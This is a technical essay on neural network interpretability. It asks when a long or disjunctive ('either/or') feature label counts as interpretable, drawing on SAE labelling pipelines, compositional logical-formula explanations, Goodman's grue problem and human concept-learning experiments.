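# Long and "Either/Or" Labels: When Does a Neural Network Feature Count as Interpretable?

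## Feature labels and how they are scored

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside a neural network. Much of the work is labelling. A researcher picks one internal part of the network, collects the inputs that activate it, and writes a label describing what those inputs have in common. A large network has far too many parts for people to label by hand, so researchers now use language models to write the labels and to grade each one on how well it predicts when its part becomes active.

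Suppose one part of a language model becomes active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, and on nothing else. The label "mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles" predicts its activity perfectly, but people could disagree about whether the label interprets it. One could say it does, because a reader of the label knows exactly when to expect activity. One could also say it doesn't, because the reader has learned only that the part responds to two unrelated things, and the label joins them with "or" when it should name a concept. This worry grows with the list, since the same method yields an accurate label for a part that is active on five or even fifty unrelated things if labels can be any length.

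### Neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A neuron is a single unit in one layer of the network. The model reads text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each token the neuron outputs a number, its activation. The neuron fires when this number is clearly above zero. A neuron that fired only on the word "blue" would be easy to label, but many neurons fire on unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Each of these kinds of input is a trigger. Researchers call a neuron with several unrelated triggers polysemantic, and one that fires on a single coherent concept monosemantic.

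The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A layer with 512 neurons can have at most 512 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can have many more that are nearly at right angles. If the text contains more concepts worth tracking than the layer has neurons, and only a few appear at a time, training can give each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons, with slight interference between concepts. Each neuron then contributes to many directions and fires when any of several unrelated concepts is present.

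Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models. It is also not the only way a neuron can become polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example of a polysemantic neuron without superposition. A model has one neuron that either fires or doesn't, and it receives four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, which never occur together and are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly after A but has to guess among three tokens after the other inputs, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on either A or B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron whose accurate label is "A or B".

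A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first in order to undo the mixing. It rewrites the vector of activations $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

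Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the $i$-th direction in the dictionary and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly it is present. The matrix $W_e$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}$, $\mathbf{b}_d$ and $\mathbf{b}_e$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The training objective is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the $f_i$, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues learned dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions from a layer of 512 neurons.

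Each entry of such a dictionary is a latent. Like a neuron, a latent has an activation on every token, so it can be labelled in the same way. In this report, a feature is the unit that someone is trying to label, whether neuron or latent. Barez and colleagues reserve the word for structures that correspond to a concept and causally matter to the model's behaviour. The neutral sense is more useful here because theirs would settle the question about Socrates and Los Angeles in advance. Latents tend to be cleaner than neurons, but the training objective does not refer to concepts, and Bricken and colleagues doubt that their latents are completely monosemantic. They suspect that some of the mixing is hidden in the weaker activations.

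### Writing and scoring a label

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that most later work adapts. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), the team ran the language model GPT-2 XL on 50,000 text samples and, for each neuron, picked out the 20 that activated it most strongly. They showed these passages and their activations to a larger model, GPT-4, which acted as the explainer by writing a short description of what the neuron fires on. GPT-4 then acted as the scorer, using only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a test text. A label is better when these predictions are closer to the real activations.

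In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open-source pipeline for labeling SAE latents. They record every latent's activations over 10 million tokens of web text, give an explainer model 40 passages of 32 tokens each with the firing tokens marked, and test the resulting label on other passages. A label's fidelity is how well it predicts activations on inputs not used to write it.

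A feature's label depends heavily on which passages the explainer receives. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the passages that activate a feature most strongly gives concise, specific labels that miss much of what the feature does, while sampling evenly across all activation strengths can give labels too broad to mean anything. Suppose the feature from the opening example fires somewhat more strongly on Socrates than on Los Angeles. If the explainer receives only the top passages, it may get none that mention Los Angeles and so label the feature "mentions of Socrates".

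Bills and colleagues grade a label by its simulation score. Let $a_t$ be the feature's real activation on token $t$ and $s_t$ the activation that the scorer predicts from the label. The score is the Pearson correlation between the two:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

where a bar denotes an average over tokens. Perfect prediction gives 1 and a useless label gives about 0. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons had labels scoring 0.8 or more, about one in 300, and that the vast majority scored poorly.

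A prediction for every token is expensive, and Paulo and colleagues argue that it also aims at the wrong thing. A latent is silent on nearly all text, so what a good label mostly has to do is tell the passages where it fires from the passages where it doesn't. The detection score measures this directly. The scorer reads the label and a mixture of firing and non-firing passages, and sorts them. One common summary of the result is balanced accuracy:

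$$\text{detection} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{firing passages sorted correctly}}{\text{all firing passages}}+\frac{\text{non-firing passages sorted correctly}}{\text{all non-firing passages}}\right)$$

Guessing gives 0.5. Other papers, including *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the scorer ranks a random firing passage above a random non-firing one. When the scorer answers only yes or no, and ties count as half, the two measures are equal.

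Suppose the feature in the opening example is either on or off, Socrates and Los Angeles are mentioned equally often, and the scorer is ideal. The full label, "mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles", then scores 1 on both measures. The label "mentions of Socrates" catches half of the passages where the feature fires and has no false positives, so its detection score is ½ × (0.5 + 1) = 0.75. For a feature that fires rarely, the simulation score $r$ is close to the square root of precision times recall, where precision is the share of the label's predicted firings that are real and recall is the share of the feature's firings that the label catches. Here that is √(1 × 0.5), or about 0.71. So a label can miss one of two equally common triggers and still score above 0.7 on both measures.

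Labels can also be too broad. In a 2024 post on its labelling software, the non-profit research group EleutherAI gave the example of a latent that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" has full recall but poor precision, while "stop after don't" is precise but has poor recall, because it misses "stop" after "won't". EleutherAI argues that simulation scoring is biased towards recall and so scores the broad label too high. The correlation formula penalises both faults equally, so the bias presumably comes from the test passages. Researchers usually mix passages where the feature fires strongly with random ones, and random passages seldom contain "stop", so they rarely expose the broad label's errors. EleutherAI concedes that detection scoring has the same weakness when the non-firing passages are random.

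The two scores don't agree especially well. Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.44 between them across about 600 latents. This is partly because detection is the easier test, since the scorer has to recognise the right sort of passage but doesn't have to locate the token on which the feature fires.

A feature's score also changes when someone repeats the test. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between features, on a scale where 1 means that every feature keeps its score and 0 means that the scores reshuffle completely. When they drew a new random set of example passages, the figure for simulation was about zero on both of the models they studied, and the figure for detection was 0.18 on one and 0.07 on the other. When they reworded the labels instead, it stayed above 0.8 for both scores. A feature's score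 therefore depends much more on which passages are drawn than on how its label is worded. Averages over many features were much more stable, so a claim that an SAE's latents have more accurate labels than neurons do is better supported than a claim that a particular latent is interpretable because its label scored 0.9.

### What "interpretable" runs together

Researchers who call a feature interpretable may mean that an accurate label for it exists, that the label is short, or that the label names one concept. All three are true in easy cases, such as the neuron for "blue", but any one can be true without the others.

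Accuracy is what the scores measure, and it is a demanding standard if one takes it literally. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats a label as the claim that a neuron fires on all and only the inputs that refer to the named concept. By that test even the labels in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates. Without a limit on length, however, the bare existence of an accurate label is a weak requirement. Anyone could list every passage in the data on which the feature fires. Testing on new passages defeats that particular list, but it does not defeat a list of triggers, because new mentions of Los Angeles keep arriving and the label keeps getting them right. (The minimum description length principle starts from this trade and charges a label for its length as well as its errors.)

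A short label that names one concept can still be inaccurate, as "text in Korean" is for the neuron that also fires on citations, dialogue and HTTP requests. Explainers often instead produce a phrase vague enough to cover everything they were shown. *NeuronScope* (2026) attributes this vagueness to the demand for a single description, and *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) likewise criticises labelling methods for assuming that each neuron encodes one concept.

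A feature can also track one concept when the only accurate label anyone can write is long. Bricken and colleagues had a latent that fired on some strings of base64, a scheme for writing arbitrary data as ordinary characters, but not on others. They could see no obvious rule, so an accurate label would have been a list of string fragments. Then they noticed that the strings it fired on decode to plain ASCII text, and a short phrase could replace the list. Only their description of the latent had changed. Researchers may not always find such a phrase. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, and they explicitly allow for concepts with no natural human description. OpenAI similarly warned in 2023 that a neuron might represent a single concept that people have no words for.

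The remaining case is "Mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles", which is accurate and six words long but about two things. A label of the form "A or B" is disjunctive, meaning that it is true of an input if at least one of its parts is true. The parts of a disjunctive label can still be related, as in "stop after don't or won't", where the two triggers plainly belong together. Both labels would pass a modest length limit and get full marks on both scores.

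Paulo and colleagues try to exclude lists earlier, in the prompt that asks the explainer for a concise description. It includes the instruction "Do not make lists of possible explanations." They acknowledge that their scores do not account for a label's length. When a feature has two triggers, the prompt discourages the only label that would score well, which is one that names both. A low score from such a pipeline may therefore mean that the feature has no pattern, or that it has two clear patterns and the explainer was instructed to look for only one.

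## Labels written as logical formulas

The length of an English label is hard to measure, and so is the number of things it names. For example, "sports fields" is two words but covers everything from bullrings to tennis courts. Some researchers avoid this problem by writing each label as a logical formula that joins concepts from a fixed list with AND, OR and NOT. The label's length is the number of concepts in the formula, and its ORs can be counted too. The method comes from work on image classifiers, so the features in this section are neurons and most of the inputs are pixels.

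### From one concept to a formula

Labelling neurons with logical formulas builds on Network Dissection, a method that Bau and colleagues published in 2017. It needs a probing dataset, a set of images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) used a probing dataset with 1,105 concepts, covering scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours. They labelled the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise places. For each image, a neuron in this layer outputs a coarse grid of activations, one per region. Mu and Andreas stretched this grid to the size of the image so that every pixel had an activation. They then set each neuron's threshold so that only the top 0.5% of its activations across all the images lay above it. The pixels above the threshold are the neuron's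 mask.

A label also picks out a set of pixels. The intersection over union (IoU) measures how well the two sets match:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both the mask and the label}}{\text{pixels in at least one of them}}$$

Intersection over union is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing. Network Dissection computes it for every concept on the list and labels the neuron with the highest-scoring one.

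Mu and Andreas kept the masks and the score but searched over formulas. There are far too many formulas to try them all. Even if no concept is used twice, 1,105 concepts and three ways of attaching each new one (OR, AND, AND NOT) give about 12 billion formulas of three terms and about 5 × 10³⁴ of ten. They therefore used a beam search of width ten. It starts from the ten best single concepts, attaches every concept to each of them in all three ways, scores the results and keeps the ten best formulas. It then extends those ten in the same way, up to a maximum length. The search labeled one neuron "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

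A little algebra shows which terms such a search will accept. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, rewrite the bottom of the fraction as the size of the neuron's mask plus the label's false positives, meaning the pixels that the label picks out where the neuron isn't firing. If a new term joined by OR brings in $h$ further pixels inside the mask and $e$ further false positives, the score changes as follows:

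$$\frac{I}{U} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{I+h}{U+e}, \qquad \text{which is an increase exactly when } \frac{h}{e} > \frac{I}{U}$$

So the new term only needs more hits per false positive than the formula's current IoU. If that IoU is 0.06, only about 6% of the new pixels need to lie inside the mask. The new concept does not have to be related to the old ones, and the condition is easiest to meet for neurons whose labels fit badly.

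### What longer formulas found

In Mu and Andreas's vision experiment, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten terms. Longer formulas increased it little, so Mu and Andreas used a limit of ten terms for the rest of their vision analysis.

Neuron 106 is their clearest case of a longer label being a better one. Its best single concept, "bullring", has an IoU of 0.05. The score rises to 0.12 with three terms and 0.17 with ten. The ten-term formula joins bullrings to seven other kinds of sports ground, including tennis courts and baseball fields, and then excludes football fields and railings. A reader can see from it that the eight alternatives are instances of a single concept, and that the neuron detects sports fields in general, except football fields. The short label is misleading because someone who had read only "bullring" would not expect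 the neuron to fire on a tennis court.

Other lists have no common theme like this. Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 neurons by hand, along with their ten-term formulas. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic. Of the 88 meaningful neurons, 50 had formulas whose words were plainly related, and 10 detected a narrower version of a listed concept, such as water that isn't blue. The other 28 responded to something visible that the words did not name, such as vertical rails. The researchers sorted the neurons by their own judgement, which the scores could not have replaced. The table shows six neurons from the paper, including two they judged polysemantic, which are listed last.

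| Neuron | Best single concept | IoU, 1 term | IoU, up to 3 | IoU, up to 10 | Verdict by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | bullring | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 | sports fields |
| 7 | vineyard | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.133 | fields of plants |
| 0 | reception | 0.075 | 0.106 | 0.107 | bars and surfaces |
| 2 | sea | 0.063 | 0.078 | 0.090 | islands, grass, water |
| 21 | bookcase | 0.063 | 0.098 | 0.116 | bookcases and fire stations |
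| 16 | ice skating rink | 0.031 | 0.064 | 0.112 | gyms, windmills, others |

Neurons 2 and 21 start from the same score, but the neuron for bookcases and fire stations gains more from the extra terms and ends up higher. Some coherent neurons score much higher than either (a detector for screens reaches 0.230), so IoU may carry some information about coherence, but no IoU cut-off would separate the coherent neurons in the table from the polysemantic ones. The number of terms is no better a guide to coherence. Neuron 0 has a ten-term formula only because adding seven terms, five of them exclusions such as "NOT desk" and "NOT bottle", raises its IoU by 0.001, and the search does not penalize extra terms.

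Mu and Andreas repeated the analysis on a network for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The concepts were common words, parts of speech and the degree of word overlap between the two sentences. Scores kept rising as formulas grew past 30 terms, so no length was an obvious stopping point. The number of terms also depends on what the formula language allows as a single term. In this experiment, one operator stood for any of the five words closest in meaning to a given word, so a five-way "or" could count as one term.

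The language network also shows that a high IoU can mean very little. Neuron 473 has a five-term formula with an IoU of 0.586, far above anything in the table, yet Mu and Andreas mark the neuron as unclear. With a few exceptions, the formula is true of any pair whose first sentence contains a noun. A label that is true of every input has an IoU equal to the share of inputs on which the neuron fires. For the vision neurons this share is 0.005 by construction, so a score of 0.1 is twenty times what such a label would get. For the language neurons, the researchers counted any activation above zero as firing. If a neuron fires on 59% of the pairs, a label that is true of every pair gets 0.59, and neuron 473's score is probably high for the same reason.

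### Fit on data the search has already seen

Every three-term formula is still available when the limit is ten, so raising the limit cannot lower the best attainable IoU on the data the search uses, whatever the neuron does. Mu and Andreas report that the rise from 0.059 to 0.099 is statistically significant, but this is not very informative when the best IoU cannot fall. La Rosa and Gilpin remark that with no limit on length the attainable maximum would tend to 1. This is slightly too strong for real annotations, because no formula can separate two pixels that carry exactly the same concepts, but removing the limit does move the maximum toward 1.

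One could test how much of the gain is real by scoring the formulas on images held out from the search, or by running the same search on untrained neurons and measuring their gain. Mu and Andreas report neither check for their curve of IoU against formula length. They report that all their ten-term formulas were unique to one neuron, compared with 42% of the single concepts, and they take this as a sign of specialisation. But with so many possible formulas, small accidental differences between neurons would also be enough to produce different formulas.

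Two of their other results are better evidence that the extra terms mean something. In the vision network, neurons with a higher IoU tend to fire on images that the network classifies correctly (a correlation of 0.31 with ten-term formulas), and the correlation gets stronger as the length limit rises. Pure noise would be unlikely to have that effect. They also tested a few individual triggers by editing images. One neuron that pushes the network towards the answer "clean room" also detects ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer from corridor to clean room. An item that looks out of place in a list can therefore be a real trigger. But these were illustrative cases, and adding the igloo did not cause the same error in the other networks they tried.

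La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, ran a formula search on untrained networks. It returned unions of colours, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", sometimes mixed with a very common concept such as sky. They call these default labels, since the search converges on them when the activations are random. Neuron 106's list of sports grounds does not resemble a default label, so the formulas do reflect something that the network learned in training. But this control only covers which concepts appear in three-term formulas. It does not measure how much IoU an untrained neuron would gain between three terms and ten, which is the ideal comparison for the rise to 0.099.

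Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, test a label by giving it to an image generator and computing the probability that the neuron responds more strongly to a generated picture than to an ordinary photograph. As a check, they used ResNet-18's output neurons, for which the correct label is known. The correct names averaged 0.98 and randomly chosen names 0.47, where 0.5 is chance. The test can detect a formula that fits only by accident, since pictures of what it describes would fail to activate the neuron. But because all the generated pictures come from the label, the test misses anything else that activates the neuron, so "bullring" might score as high as the full list of sports grounds.

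### Long formulas that still miss most of the firing

An IoU of 0.099 is low in absolute terms. If the label and the neuron's mask are equally large, about 18% of each overlaps the other. La Rosa and colleagues measured the two kinds of error separately for three-term formulas from Mu and Andreas's method, whose mean IoU in their experiment was 0.08. On average, 18% of the pixels that the label picked out were in the neuron's mask (precision), and the label covered 15% of the mask (recall).

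A low IoU does not prove that a label is wrong, because pixel overlap may be too strict a test. The neuron's grid is too coarse to follow the outline of an object, and the threshold limits the score. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels and the mask is fixed at 0.5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even for a neuron that fires only on that concept. But La Rosa and colleagues also counted whole images, where outlines matter much less. A neuron's firing overlapped the labelled region at all in only 14% of the images where it fired strongly, so in most of those images the formula did not account for any of the strong firing.

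Mu and Andreas acknowledge that considerable behaviour remains unexplained, and suggest noisy activations, errors by the neurons and concepts missing from the dataset as possible reasons. A ten-term formula for a typical neuron therefore gives ten of the better guesses about what triggers it, and the full list could be much longer.

### Separate formulas for separate activation ranges

Everything so far concerns the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations. La Rosa and colleagues extended the method to the rest. Their procedure, clustered compositional explanations, uses a standard clustering algorithm to divide a neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges, then searches for a separate formula of up to three terms for each range. To speed up the search, they compute a quick upper bound on each candidate's IoU and skip candidates that cannot have the highest IoU. This cuts the average number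 of formulas that need an exact IoU calculation from 39,656 to 129, and the time per neuron from over an hour to under two minutes.

The mean IoU was 0.27 in the lowest activation range and 0.09 in the highest. However, 93% of the lowest ranges, and none of the highest, had the same sort of default labels as the untrained networks. As with neuron 473, the least informative labels got the best scores, so the higher IoU doesn't mean that neurons are easiest to interpret when they are barely active.

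A neuron's lower activation ranges seem to be worth labelling, because the network does not appear to use only the peaks. La Rosa's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), reports an experiment in which the narrow top range and the wider ranges had similar effects on the network's predictions.

When La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand, they counted a neuron as coherent only if its labels were related across all five activation ranges. About 85% were polysemantic by this test, which is stricter than the one Mu and Andreas used when they found 31% in the top range alone. For example, neuron 368 responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different strengths. Neuron 455, which is coherent, detects streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. The researchers warn that these judgements are subjective and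 that the percentages are only an indication. The 85% figure fits what Bricken and colleagues suspected about the weaker activations of their latents.

The length limit is also less restrictive here than it seems. Five formulas of three terms each can name up to fifteen concepts, and together they form one long "either/or" label in which each alternative has its own range of strengths.

### Formulas with a guarantee

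A beam search can miss the best formula because it discards all but a few candidates at each step and never returns to them. La Rosa and Gilpin's algorithm instead computes, for each partial formula, the highest and lowest IoU that any permitted extension could reach. It drops a partial formula only when its highest possible IoU is below one that another candidate is sure to reach, and it stops when no candidates remain. It finds the best formula for the given concepts and maximum length, provided that no concept appears twice and terms are added one at a time. On a dataset with many overlapping concepts, this took about 96 minutes per neuron, roughly as long as a beam search with no shortcuts.

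With a limit of three terms and a beam width of five, beam search returned a suboptimal formula for 9% of the neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. For these neurons, the optimal formulas raised the mean IoU only from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18, and by less in the other two networks. Averaged over all neurons, the increase is below 0.001 in each network, so earlier averages for short formulas are still accurate. Mu and Andreas used a wider beam but also much longer formulas, so this comparison does not show how far their formulas are from optimal.

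Replacing the beam search formulas with optimal ones changed the labels more than the scores. For neuron 39 of ResNet-18, beam search found "(bed AND NOT black) OR pillow", with an IoU of 0.0435. The optimal formula, "(pillow OR pool table) OR swimming pool", has an IoU of 0.0466 but looks more polysemantic. For neuron 41, the optimal formula keeps butchers' shops but replaces "rubble" and "meat" with pink mountains, which raises the IoU by 0.0004. If differences this small decide which formula a researcher sees, they could also decide whether the researcher judges a neuron interpretable from its formula alone.

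Sometimes a beam search and the optimal algorithm return different formulas with the same score. In one case, the beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no images of ball pits in dining rooms, so it can't be used to test this. The optimal algorithm applied the exclusion only to flowers, and some images do show flowers in dining rooms.

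La Rosa and Gilpin say that formulas can only partly capture polysemantic neurons, and that how much they capture depends on the maximum formula length. When several quite different formulas score almost the same, they suspect that the neuron encodes more than a formula of that length can express. One could raise the limit or report all the near-best formulas, but they note that both make the result harder to interpret. They think describing such neurons properly will probably take longer formulas with a freer structure, even if these are harder to understand. In practice, they allow at most three terms because long explanations would not help people understand the neuron, so there is no room to list a fourth trigger.

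La Rosa and colleagues also state that lengthening a formula can raise its IoU artificially. They limit formulas to three terms and report five other measures alongside IoU. Under this limit, one term and three count as equally good, so one might instead subtract a small penalty for each term. A penalty would remove the last seven terms of neuron 0's formula, which add only 0.0001 each. But going from three terms to ten adds about 0.007 per term both for neuron 106, which detects sports fields, and for neuron 16, which responds to gyms and windmills, so a penalty could hardly keep one of these formulas and reject the other.

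## When a list of triggers names one concept

For one of their vision neurons, Mu and Andreas give the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The neuron detects vertical rails, which connect the pictures even though the words have no obvious connection. The image annotators had not marked rails as a concept, so the formula search could only name some of the things that have them. Mu and Andreas found 28 such neurons among the 88 they judged meaningful. Counting those 28 as polysemantic would raise the polysemantic share of the sample from 31% to 53%.

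The length of a description depends on the available vocabulary as well as on the thing described. Swedish has no everyday word for "grandmother", only "mormor" for a mother's mother and "farmor" for a father's mother. A feature that fires on mentions of grandmothers therefore has a one-word label in English and an "either/or" label in Swedish. If someone coined the word "socrangeles" for whatever is either Socrates or Los Angeles, the feature from the opening example would have a one-word label too. Most people would say that "grandmother" names one concept and "socrangeles" doesn't, but they can't base this distinction on the length of the label or on whether it contains an "or".

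### Grue and natural properties

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem since the 1950s, when Nelson Goodman coined the word "grue". Something is grue if it is green before some future time *t* or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. But if emeralds are grue, they will be blue after *t*, and nobody thinks the evidence supports that. In Goodman's terms, "green" is projectible, meaning that people can reasonably extend it from the cases they have seen to new ones, and "grue" is not.

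Whether a word is defined as a disjunction depends on which words are treated as basic. Suppose "grue" means green before *t* or blue after it, and "bleen" means blue before *t* or green after it. People whose basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue before *t* or bleen after *t*", which is as long as our definition of "grue". Feature labels have the same problem. "Mentions of Socrates" and "mentions of Socrates or of a city founded in 2050" would get the same score on practically any text that exists today.

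According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), Goodman concluded that the only reason to prefer "green" is its entrenchment in how people classify things, which could be a historical accident. The philosopher W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped human perception to pick up useful properties, and that recognising green things helped our ancestors while recognising grue things did not. On Goodman's view, the rails neuron would count as having one concept only if people happened to have a settled category for rails. Quine's view at least explains why people agree about such cases. However, a neural network has a different history from ours, and the properties useful to it need not be the ones people find natural.

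Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, objects that Goodman's argument depends on a perfect symmetry between the two vocabularies. Detectors often break that symmetry. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) points out that anyone can observe grueness with a colour detector and a clock. A detector for green doesn't need the clock, so a researcher who suspected that a feature tracked grue could check whether it responds to the date. This check helps with grue but not much with rails or tennis courts, since any definition of these in pixels would be enormous.

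Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, treated properties as classes of actual and possible things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains that, on this view, every set of objects, however mixed, has a matching property. Being Socrates or Los Angeles is then as much a property as being a grandmother, so we need some further way to distinguish them. Lewis proposed that some properties are more natural than others. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, give the example of negative charge, which for Lewis is far more natural than the disjunctive property of being negatively charged or part of a spoon.

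This seems right about the spoon, but applying it to features requires a way of ranking properties. Lewis looked to physics for the perfectly natural properties, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* warns against expecting a list of them before physicists have a final theory. Given such a list, one could rank every other property by the length of its definition. But "tennis court" would have an extremely long definition in terms of charge and mass, so adding a second, unrelated item to it might make little difference to the length. The ranking could also depend on which ways of building complex predicates one allows, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties*. The notes add that the philosopher Theodore Sider would also count factors other than length, such as whether a property figures in simple and strong generalisations.

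I don't think any of this amounts to a criterion for labels.

*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* objects that philosophers introduced natural kinds to explain which properties are projectible, so anyone who equates natural properties with projectible ones can't then use them to say which properties *should* be projectible. The same circularity arises with features if "names one concept" just means "sounds natural to us". But researchers can test projectibility by checking whether some of a feature's triggers help predict the others.

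### How the length of a rule affects learning

Psychologists have measured which categories people find hard to learn, and this gives some evidence about length. In 1961 Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins tested six people on categories of simple shapes. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994), in *Comparing models of rule-based classification learning*, repeated the study with 120 students. The eight stimuli differ along three dimensions with two values each, such as shape (square or triangle), colour (black or white) and size (large or small). Four belong to one category and four to the other. The learner sees one stimulus at a time, guesses its category and gets feedback. There are six types of division if we ignore which dimension plays which role.

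Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, noticed that the difficulty of the six types increases with the length of the shortest logical formula for each category. He measured length in literals, counting each mention of a feature value as one. A plain list of four stimuli with three values each takes 12 literals, but most such lists can be shortened. For example, "large squares or small squares" reduces to "squares", while "black squares or white triangles" needs all four of its literals.

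| Type | Example of the rule | Literals (Feldman) | Shortest formula | Errors with shapes | Rank with colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | squares | 1 | 1 | 1.0% | 1 |
| II | black squares or white triangles | 4 | 4 | 3.2% | 5 |
| III | large squares or small black shapes | 6 | 4 | 6.1% | 3 |
| IV | at least two of: square, black, large | 6 | 5 | 6.5% | 2 |
| V | squares, but with one square swapped for a triangle | 6 | 6 | 7.5% | 4 |
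| VI | in effect, a list of the four stimuli | 10 | 10 | 14.3% | 6 |

The error rates come from Nosofsky and colleagues, who found no significant differences among Types III, IV and V. Feldman's lengths match this pattern exactly, but he simplified the formulas with heuristics that don't always find the shortest one. The rules in the table for Types III and IV need only four and five literals. With these corrections, Types II and III are equally long, but people made about twice as many errors on Type III. Shepard and colleagues attributed this difference to attention, because people can ignore one dimension in Type II, whereas Type III depends on all three.

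Feldman also ran a much broader experiment, in which he showed 215 people pictures of "amoebas" with three or four two-valued features and tested 41 types of concept. Participants studied all the examples and non-examples of a species for a few seconds, then sorted the amoebas from memory. Accuracy fell as the formulas got longer, and was higher when there were fewer examples than non-examples. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variation in accuracy. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, suggested that Boolean complexity (the length of the shortest formula) measures how natural a concept is, at least in this restricted domain.

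If that held for feature labels, "Socrates or Los Angeles" would be a very natural concept, because it has only two literals, like "large and black". Earlier psychologists had found that people learn "and" rules more easily than "or" rules, but Feldman attributes this to the size of the sets. With two features, "A and B" is true of one of the four combinations and "A or B" is true of three, so under the "or" rule the examples outnumber the non-examples. Mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles together make up a tiny share of all text, so set size wouldn't make this label less natural either.

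These experiments also start from a given vocabulary. Participants could see which features mattered, and the formulas use exactly those features. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996), in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*, gave 288 students the same six problems using patches of colour that varied in hue, brightness and saturation, which people find hard to attend to separately. Type II fell from second easiest to fifth (last column of the table), although its formula hadn't changed. The comparison needs some caution because the difference between Types II and V was not significant and the students learned more slowly overall than in the earlier studies. In *Pigeon category learning* (Navarro, 2019), pigeons also did poorly on Type II and showed no sign of using a rule.

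Formula length also depends on the choice of connectives. If the formula language had a symbol for "an odd number of these are true", Type VI would shrink from ten literals to three. It would then be shorter than Type III, which would still need four, even though people find Type VI the hardest.

Language models, which write most feature labels, have a similar difficulty with long rules. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) gave models 20 labelled examples of an invented word for a quantity and asked whether the word applied to a new case. The largest model, Qwen2-72B, was right 90% of the time when the rule had one logical or arithmetical operator and 74% when it had five. The researchers note that newer models may behave differently. If the models that write labels share this weakness, they may miss the rule behind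 a complicated feature even when a fairly compact rule exists.

The experiments support measuring the shortest equivalent of a feature label rather than the label as written. They do not show that a short label names one concept, and simplifying "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" cannot produce "vertical rails" if the vocabulary has no term for rails. The experiments also measure how hard a rule is to learn from examples, whereas someone reading a label already has the rule.

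### Testing whether triggers belong together

The most direct test is to look for a property that all the triggers share, as Mu and Andreas did with the rails. This alone is too easy to pass, since even Socrates and Los Angeles share the property of having a proper name. The property should also predict when the feature fires about as well as the list does. "Proper names" fails because it also covers Napoleon and Paris. "Vertical rails" may well pass, but the dataset has no annotations for rails, so Mu and Andreas could not calculate an IoU for it and relied on looking at the pictures.

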